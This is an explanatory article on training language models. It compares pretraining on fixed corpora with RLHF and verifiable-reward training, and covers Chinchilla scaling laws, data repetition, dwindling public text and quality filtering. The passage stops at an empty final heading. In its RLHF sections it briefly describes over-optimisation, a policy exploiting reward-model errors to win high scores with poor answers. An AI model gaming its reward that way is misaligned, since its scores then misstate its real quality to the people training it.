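# Human feedback versus fixed text corpora in training language models: what each adds to model quality and how their returns diminish

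## The two ways of improving a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers improve it in two main ways. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in a corpus, a very large body of text that stays fixed during training. In training on feedback, the model generates answers, a person or a program judges them, and developers adjust the model to make the better answers more likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in both ways.

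More pretraining requires text and compute, the arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOPs). Training on feedback also requires compute, plus either people's time or a stock of problems whose answers a program can check.

### Predicting the next token

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model reads the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of, say, 0.6. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6, so a confident miss costs far more than a mild doubt. For a text of *T* tokens the losses add up:

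$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would alter this sum, moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of text. When researchers report "the loss" of a model, they usually mean the average loss per token on text held out from training, where a lower value is better.

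Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each token the model has to predict. Many tokens are hard to predict without some grasp of the subject. For example, predicting the last line of a worked sum requires arithmetic, and predicting the word "Paris" above requires geography.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training after pretraining, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model produced the right name and then continued with other politicians, old news items and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been trained on human feedback, gave the name and the dates in two sentences.

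### One prompt through RLHF

The best-known way of getting from the first behaviour to the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern that ChatGPT followed. The method is easiest to see with a single prompt, such as "Why does bread rise?"

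Training with human feedback starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A contractor writes a good answer to each prompt, and the developer trains the base model on these answers with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. This is still text prediction, but on a small, carefully made set of examples. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and had about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

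The SFT model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it will give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose answer A explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps, while answer B mentions only that air expands in the oven. An annotator reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference comparison. It shows only that A is better than B; with another prompt, both answers might be wrong.

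The developer now fits a reward model to many such records. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, so that it puts out one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. The link between numbers and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, in which the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

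$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training the reward model means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted 69% chance that a person picks A. If the annotator does pick A, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.17 and the model is corrected more. Adding ten points to every score would not change the prediction or the loss, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

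For InstructGPT, this step used 33,000 prompts. According to Lambert, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, written π, meaning a probability distribution over answers. It receives fresh prompts and writes answers, and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all, since the reward model stood in for the annotators. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

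$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures the distance: it is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen answers of the kind the SFT model writes. Far from those its scores are guesswork, and a policy under enough pressure will end up with answers that score well and read badly. This is over-optimisation.

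The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective's exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If the SFT model gives answers like A 20% of the time and answers like B 80%, then with the scores above, A rises to about 65% when β is 0.4 and to 99.9% when β is 0.1. The formula only reweights answers that already had some probability, which is one reason people dispute whether feedback adds skill or selects among skills the model already has.

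Three methods for this optimisation come up again and again in the research:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score better than a second, learned network predicted, and caps how far a batch of answers can push the policy.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.
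- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and without fresh answers, and adjusts the policy directly on stored preference comparisons.

### Where the feedback comes from

The judge in the bread example was a paid annotator, and paid annotation is expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract for about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries, as one of the smaller ones. Annotators also have biases that the reward model learns, such as preferring answers that are long, neatly formatted or in agreement with what the person asking already believes. The expense recurs because comparisons work best on-policy, that is, on answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, so comparisons of older answers become less useful as the model changes.

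Developers can also collect feedback from users of a released product. These user signals include clicking a thumb up or down, choosing between two answers, correcting a mistake, and keeping or undoing an edit the model made to a document. Each additional signal costs the developer very little, and a popular product can collect many, but users aren't working from instructions and their signals can be weak. For example, ChatGPT once asked Lambert to choose between two answers with almost the same content. Some companies train on such choices, and others use them only to compare models.

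Automatic checks need no human judgment of the output. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes out its reasoning and ends with a number in an agreed format. A program extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable, and they call training with it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is central to training the "reasoning" models that became common from late 2024.

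Results from RLVR don't necessarily apply to RLHF, or the reverse, even though the two can use the same algorithms, because their rewards differ. RLVR checks the final answer, and this check is seldom wrong, though it will pass a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. The reward model in RLHF only approximates human judgment, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. This difference affects how long training remains useful. Many teams that build reasoning models have removed the KL penalty altogether, which Lambert connects with a reward that is less prone to over-optimisation.

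A run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Checking each new answer takes only compute, whereas each new human comparison takes a person's time.

Progress also stalls for different reasons. In RLVR, if every sampled answer to a maths problem is right, or every one is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Several teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and they need new ones as it improves. Preference comparisons avoid this difficulty because an annotator can still pick the less bad of two wrong answers, but they are limited by the accuracy of the judgments and of the reward model fitted to them. So steady gains in competition mathematics from more RLVR compute are evidence about mathematics whose answers a program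 can check. They do not show how much ten times as many human comparisons would improve the clarity of an explanation, which no program can simply mark right or wrong.

Much published work on preferences also replaces human annotators with another language model, or with a reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth. These simulated preferences are nearly as cheap as automatic checks, but they inherit the judge's faults. Language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers and text that resembles their own. Results from simulated preferences need to be labelled separately from those based on human preferences or verifiable rewards.

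### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers use the word "offline" for two different situations. In pretraining, the corpus exists before training begins and nobody judges anything the model writes. DPO in its usual form trains on preference comparisons that also exist before training begins. Somebody sampled answers, often from other models, collected judgments on them and stored the pairs. These comparisons are still feedback, though not on what the policy is writing now.

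Online training is the opposite of this second sense: the policy writes new answers during training, and each answer receives a score. RLHF with PPO is a hybrid because the policy writes new answers, but the reward model was trained on comparisons that people made earlier.

Lambert sums up several studies that compare reinforcement learning with DPO, in which reinforcement learning comes out slightly ahead. One suggested reason is that the stored pairs used in DPO contain answers from other models, or from earlier versions of the same model, which the model being trained might rarely write. These studies compare fresh feedback with stored feedback, so they don't show whether feedback improves a model more than additional pretraining text does.

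### Measuring quality

Loss is the natural yardstick for pretraining. It is cheap and changes smoothly, but it measures the prediction of text, and a policy that has learned to give short, direct answers may well predict ordinary web pages worse than it used to. For problems with a definite answer, researchers instead count successes. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves with a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on a different family of language models, gives the usual estimate, which goes back to 2021. Sample *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

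$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. Where there is no definite answer, people compare the outputs of two models side by side, and the human win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins.

These measures can rank two models differently. On a test of ten problems, model A might solve five every time and the other five never, while model B has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem.

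| Sampled answers per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

Model A scores far higher than model B on pass@1 but far lower on pass@10. A is therefore better for someone who asks once and has to trust the reply, while B is better for a programmer with a test suite that can pick the one working program out of ten. Either model could have the higher human win rate, depending on how the two write.

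Real models do this as well. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes the plot at the centre of the dispute about RLVR, in which the trained model scores higher than its base model with one sample but lower with 256. For agents that use tools, however, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained model's lead widens with more samples. Win rates and some test scores had already moved in opposite directions with InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores, relative to GPT-3, on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They could largely undo this loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

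Any claim that a model is "better", or about returns, therefore needs a stated measure. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made RLVR famous. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. According to Lambert, the share that goes to reinforcement learning has grown since, but that may only mean that developers had neglected it before. A developer with a working model and another million dollars could buy compute to train on more text, pay people to clean the text it already has, sign two half-million-dollar annotation contracts, or commission new problems with checkers. The developer has to decide where the next unit of money, compute or human effort would help most, and the easy gains from each option may already be gone.

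## What more text buys, and what happens when it runs short

A developer who is thinking of buying more text can estimate beforehand how far the loss will fall. The usual tool for this comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their final losses:

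$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained to test it.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Writers have choices about what to put next, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong, and *E* should correspond to that unpredictability. The size term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters. The data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens.

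### What a doubling is worth

Take a model of 70 billion parameters, and double its training text twice:

| Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 | 0.029 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.884 | 0.024 |

Each doubling of the text cuts the data term by about 18%, since 2 to the power −0.28 is about 0.82. The second doubling needs twice as many new tokens as the first and yields a smaller reduction, so each new token lowers the term by only about two-fifths as much. Halving the data term takes nearly twelve times as much text.

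The law also shows how to divide a compute budget between model size and text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOPs, so at a fixed budget a bigger model has to train on less text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so limited text added five times as much to its loss as limited size. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the law predicts a loss of 1.94 for it, against 1.99 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should scale parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had earlier advised using most of any new compute to increase model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as big on only 1.8 times as much text.

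The published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's plots and refitted the formula. They had noticed that the original error margins were implausibly narrow and would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that the coefficients were wrong because its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

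The new fit has *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, the data term at 1.4 trillion tokens is now 0.075, and the two doublings lower the loss by 0.017 and 0.013. Returns still diminish, but there is less left to gain from text at this scale than the published fit implied. The old coefficients also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work has found the result robust to sizable perturbations.

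Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the longest of the recovered runs used 318 billion tokens (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026), and even the first row of the table above lies well outside that range. The formula also assumes that the value of extra text doesn't depend on model size. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which it does. On one large set of runs, that version cut the error in predicting the results of longer training by more than half, though it hardly helped with the most distant predictions.

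### Training past the optimum

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. Developers of small models therefore train on far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family, has about a billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,700 per parameter.

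The corrected law gives a rough estimate of how much such a model could still improve. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the size term adds 0.17 to the loss and the data term adds 0.03. Another 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.007. These figures are only a guide, because the law was fitted on a different corpus and this model is far outside the fitted range. But they suggest that a developer with a heavily trained small model would gain much more from a larger model than from more text of the same kind.

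### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. When a developer runs out of new text, the obvious option is to train on the same corpus again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much this helps in more than 400 training runs on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

They assumed that each repetition of the corpus keeps a fixed share of the value of the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

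$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *D*′ is the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good. *D*′ then takes the place of *D* in the Chinchilla formula. The constant *R*\* sets how fast the value fades, and the best fit was 15.4, which means that each repetition is worth about 6% less than the last. With a corpus of 1 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

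| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Added by the final pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.85 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion | 0.39 trillion |
| 64 | 64 trillion | 16.1 trillion | 0.02 trillion |

Every pass over the same text takes the same compute. Four passes are nearly as good as four times the text, but the sixty-fourth adds almost nothing, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.4 trillion fresh tokens. The training runs support the value of the first few passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

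Extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes (the constant is 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for passes). Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advise developers who are short of text to use more of their additional compute for extra passes than for a larger model. With 25 billion unique tokens and the same compute, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal number reached a lower loss than a model of the optimal size. Code can also make up for some of the missing text. Replacing up to half of the English text with Python did not lower scores on English-language tasks.

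Too much repetition can make a model overfit, which means it learns the particulars of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula does not account for this, because it treats excess repetition as useless but never harmful. The team saw overfitting, for example in models trained for 44 passes, and left most such runs out of the fit. They expected that better regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a model from memorising, would prevent it.

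### How far a fixed corpus stretches

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, took up that suggestion. They fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, loss rose after too many passes over the corpus, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss with these settings was 3.75.

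Their remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Developers have usually set its strength to about 0.1 since GPT-3, but the best value for the largest models in this experiment was 3.2, about thirty times the usual strength. With that change, and with the learning rate and number of passes retuned for each model size, bigger models were always better, and the losses closely followed a curve that levels off at 3.43.

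Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately on the same text from different random starts, did better still. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit as both the number and size of the models grow was 3.17. One explanation is that each model learns a different part of what the text contains.

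The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That recipe already repeats the corpus, so this saving is in addition to the gain from repetition. But the 5.17 figure comes from a series of extrapolations to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

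Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original corpus. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They also continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text, a more practical case. An ensemble of eight models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens of the same dataset averaged 39.2%. A single model trained repeatedly on the 4 billion tokens reached 35.8%, which means much of the benefit depended on training eight models. Stronger weight decay didn't help here.

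The largest corpus in the main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about one twenty-thousandth of what the biggest recent models are trained on. The fitted curves suggest that the saving stays roughly constant as the corpus grows, but nobody has shown this at close to the scale of those models.

### How much public text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. They started with 510 trillion tokens of raw web text, calculated from the size of Google's index and the average length of a web page. They judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, then scaled the remainder up because developers can train on it several times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

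The 300 trillion is therefore a count of effective tokens. Epoch AI says that allowing for repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, which implies roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

Among the 2026 models below, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest token count, at 33 trillion. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller Japanese project that used 10.5 trillion.

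| Model | Year | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 5% |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | 1.1 billion | 5 trillion | 1.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 11% |

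These counts are only loosely comparable. Motif 3, another 2026 model, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) packs more text into each one. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares. A count can also include repeated passes and text written by other models, so a count of 33 trillion tokens may represent less public human writing than that.

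In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the whole stock in a single training run between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They based this partly on training sets having grown 2.4 times a year. Two years of such growth from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have led to about 86 trillion, far above DeepSeek's figure. Published training runs have therefore fallen behind the forecast, though some leading developers keep their counts secret, so larger runs may well exist. In 2022, the team had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm.

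Using up the stock of text wouldn't stop progress at once. Epoch AI estimates from the Chinchilla scaling law that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still make gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute by building ever larger models, before progress levelled off. Text runs out much sooner for particular subjects and languages. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 100 million tokens as one of their test cases because a common web collection has roughly that much text in Basque or Punjabi after filtering.

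### Why lower loss doesn't improve every skill equally

All of these calculations are about loss, but people use more text to get better answers. Lower loss generally goes with better answers. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a varied collection of text, and it averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on average on three standard tests.

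Chinchilla's lead over Gopher varied widely by subject. It was almost 18 points ahead in conceptual physics, level in machine learning, and behind in four subjects: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of this may be chance, as the college mathematics exam has only 100 questions. Still, Chinchilla scored lower on that exam even though it was better than Gopher at predicting mathematical text.

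Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. The first doubling in the worked example lowered the average loss by 0.029. If that gain were spread evenly, the model would give each correct token a probability about 3% higher, and hardly anyone would notice. If it all fell on the 1% of tokens that require, say, long division, the loss on those tokens would drop by 2.9, and their probability would rise about eighteenfold. Someone who saw only the average could not tell whether the model had improved slightly everywhere or gained a new ability.

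Tests also turn probabilities into right and wrong answers, so the same improvement in a model can change its scores by very different amounts. If a problem has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 12% of such problems. At 95% it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. On a one-step problem, the same improvements would raise the score only from 90% to 99%. A steady fall in loss can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score on one test and almost no change on another.

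The mix of text matters as well. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared corpora with different amounts of code, they scored the models on 19 language tasks instead of by loss, because each model had learned to predict a different kind of text. Scores on two of the tasks, one of them a reasoning task, jumped as soon as the corpus contained any code. Developers use this in practice. The LLM-jp-4 team, for example, switched to a mixture with more mathematics and code for the last 4.2 trillion tokens of training.

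Skills also differ in whether anything else can substitute for pretraining. DeepSeek-V4's two versions were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Flash has less than a fifth of the parameters of Pro. After further training on feedback, Flash came close to Pro on reasoning when DeepSeek allowed it longer chains of thought. It still trailed on tests of knowledge, where longer reasoning usually can't make up for facts a model never learned.

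Some qualities of a model's output hardly change as its loss falls. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each generate 25,000 pieces of text without a prompt, then used an automatic classifier to score them for insults, threats and other toxic language. The average scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. Web pages contain plenty of abuse, so there is no reason to expect a model that predicts them more accurately to produce less of it, but annotators who compare two answers can choose the more civil one.

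## How the quality of text changes its value

The Chinchilla law counts all tokens equally, so a page of spam adds as much to *D* as a page from a textbook. Developers assume that some text is more useful than the rest, and they discard most web text before pretraining. But stricter filtering leaves less text, and a developer who runs short has to repeat what is left, accept worse text, or use a language model to rewrite text.

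### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, starts from the part of the archive collected before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens of plain text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the DCLM-Baseline filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens to see how much they remove.

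The language filter scores each document on how likely it is to be English and drops those below a threshold. The repetition filter splits a document into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and drops it if too many are identical. The stop-word filter drops documents with fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which removes text like lists of product codes.

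| Filter | Share of the raw tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only, applied alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition, applied alone | 45.3% |
| Stop words, applied alone | 50.4% |
| These three and similar rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

The first three filters and several others together pass 13% of the text. If the first three worked independently, they alone would pass only 6.4%, so they must often reject the same documents. A page in Thai, for example, fails both the language test and the stop-word test.

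The last stage removes near-copies and then applies a quality classifier, a small program that scores documents by the words they contain. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, the classifier's examples of good text were answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions with answers. Its examples of ordinary text came from RefinedWeb. "High quality" therefore means text that reads like a helpful explanation. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw text. The sample kept a slightly higher share, probably because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

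Models trained on text chosen by other definitions of quality have different strengths. The Apple team built a filter, BETR, that ranks web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen tests. When the filter targeted ten standard tests, a model trained on the pages it selected matched the scores of one trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the compute. The reduction was tenfold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but less than twofold on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. But on 39 other tests, the same model averaged 44.2, while a model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3. When the team selected pages that resembled code from GitHub, the average on the ten tests fell below that of a model trained on unfiltered text, though a developer of a programming assistant might still want those pages.

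### A quality term in the scaling law

The simplest way to put quality into the Chinchilla law is to add one number for it, as Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, did:

$$L(N, D, Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}}$$

*Q* is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse. In the experiments it was simply the share of documents that the researchers had left intact. They corrupted up to half the documents in a web corpus by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones, then trained a small eight-layer model for one pass over the result. From 63 such runs they estimated *B* = 1,442, β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Every run used the same model size, so the size term and *E* merge into one constant, 3.439. The formula then predicts these losses:

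| Tokens in the corpus | All documents clean | Half the documents corrupted | Corrupted half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.421 | 4.735 | 4.731 |
| 1 billion | 3.834 | 3.960 | 3.958 |
| 10 billion | 3.598 | 3.648 | 3.648 |

Deleting the corrupted documents would barely change the loss, but it would halve the compute. *D* tokens of quality *Q* are worth *D* × *Q*^(γ/β) clean tokens, and here γ/β is almost exactly 1, so the model learned almost nothing from the corrupted documents but wasn't harmed by them either. In a second experiment, on translation, the ratio was about 0.7, so the model still learned something from the damaged sentence pairs.

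Subramanyam and colleagues knew *Q* only because they had damaged the text themselves. Nobody knows the *Q* of a real web crawl, where bad text is rarely a string of random tokens and most pages are neither perfect nor worthless.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, instead divided a cleaned crawl into six bands by classifier score, from the top 5% down to the bottom 20%. Their formula, developed at ByteDance, adds up the information a model gains from each band *d*:

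$$I = \sum_{d} f_d \, M_d \, \log K \left(1 - e^{-\lambda R_d / \log K}\right)$$

*M* is the number of unique tokens from the band, *R* is how often the model reads them, *K* is the total number of training tokens, and *f* is the information per token. Because of the bracketed term, each further reading adds less than the one before. Loss falls slowly as *I* grows, in proportion to *I*<sup>−0.044</sup>.

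In the fitted formula, each band holds about 40% as much information per token as the band above it. It therefore pays to bring in fresh text from the second band once rereading the top band has become worth less than 40% of a first reading. The constant λ increases with model size, which means that larger models exhaust a text in fewer passes and need variety sooner. The best mixtures for a corpus of 500 billion tokens show the result:

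| Model size | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Almost nothing comes from the bottom 60%, even in the last row. These mixtures are calculated, but Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on one such mixture, and it did better than models trained on the other mixtures they tried. The formula was fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models of up to 7 billion with an average error of 0.15%. It is less good at choosing between similar mixtures, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and measured loss over 25 new ones. The "loss" in this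 work is converted from scores on five tests, and is not the usual error in predicting held-out text.

### Purity against repetition

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the trade-off between quality and repetition. Each training run mixed text from a small, high-scoring pool, repeated as often as necessary, with ordinary DCLM text that never repeated. The strictest pool held the top 1% of documents by classifier score, only 26 million tokens. Wider pools held the top 5%, 10% or 20%.

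After 30 billion training tokens, the pool from the 90th to the 99th percentile had produced a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. The wider pool did better even though the test text was also used to train the classifier, which should have favoured the strictest selection. The top 1% did worse because it was repeated too often. If it supplies a tenth of a 30-billion-token run, the model reads it about 115 times. It avoided early overfitting only at a 10% share of the run, whereas text from the wider pool could make up 40%. A narrower pool starting at the 95th percentile was ahead early in training, but the wider pool overtook it after about 5 billion tokens.

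Repeating scarce text did much less harm when it was mixed with fresh general text than when the whole corpus was repeated. Across more than 2,000 runs, including some with scarce German, French or Swahili text, repeating the scarce text 15 to 20 times often gave the best results. When Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a whole corpus, about four passes were nearly as good as new text. The fresh general text seems to keep a model from memorising the scarce part. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before they did, so a developer with little target text is still better off with a larger model and a smaller share of that text in the mixture.

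The point at which repetition hurts also varies with the subject and the type of model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports clear losses from replacing fresh text with repeated text in code, medicine and Wikipedia, with effects that depended heavily on the domain. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, overfitted more to repeated text than ordinary ("dense") models did. Training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but the best choice was probably somewhere between the two.

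Small trial runs are misleading because they repeat scarce text less often than full runs do. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of specialist text and tests a mixture that is 10% specialist text in a run of 10 billion tokens. The trial uses that text once, but a full run of 1 trillion tokens with the same mixture would use it 100 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference as one reason mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at full size.

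### When unfiltered text wins

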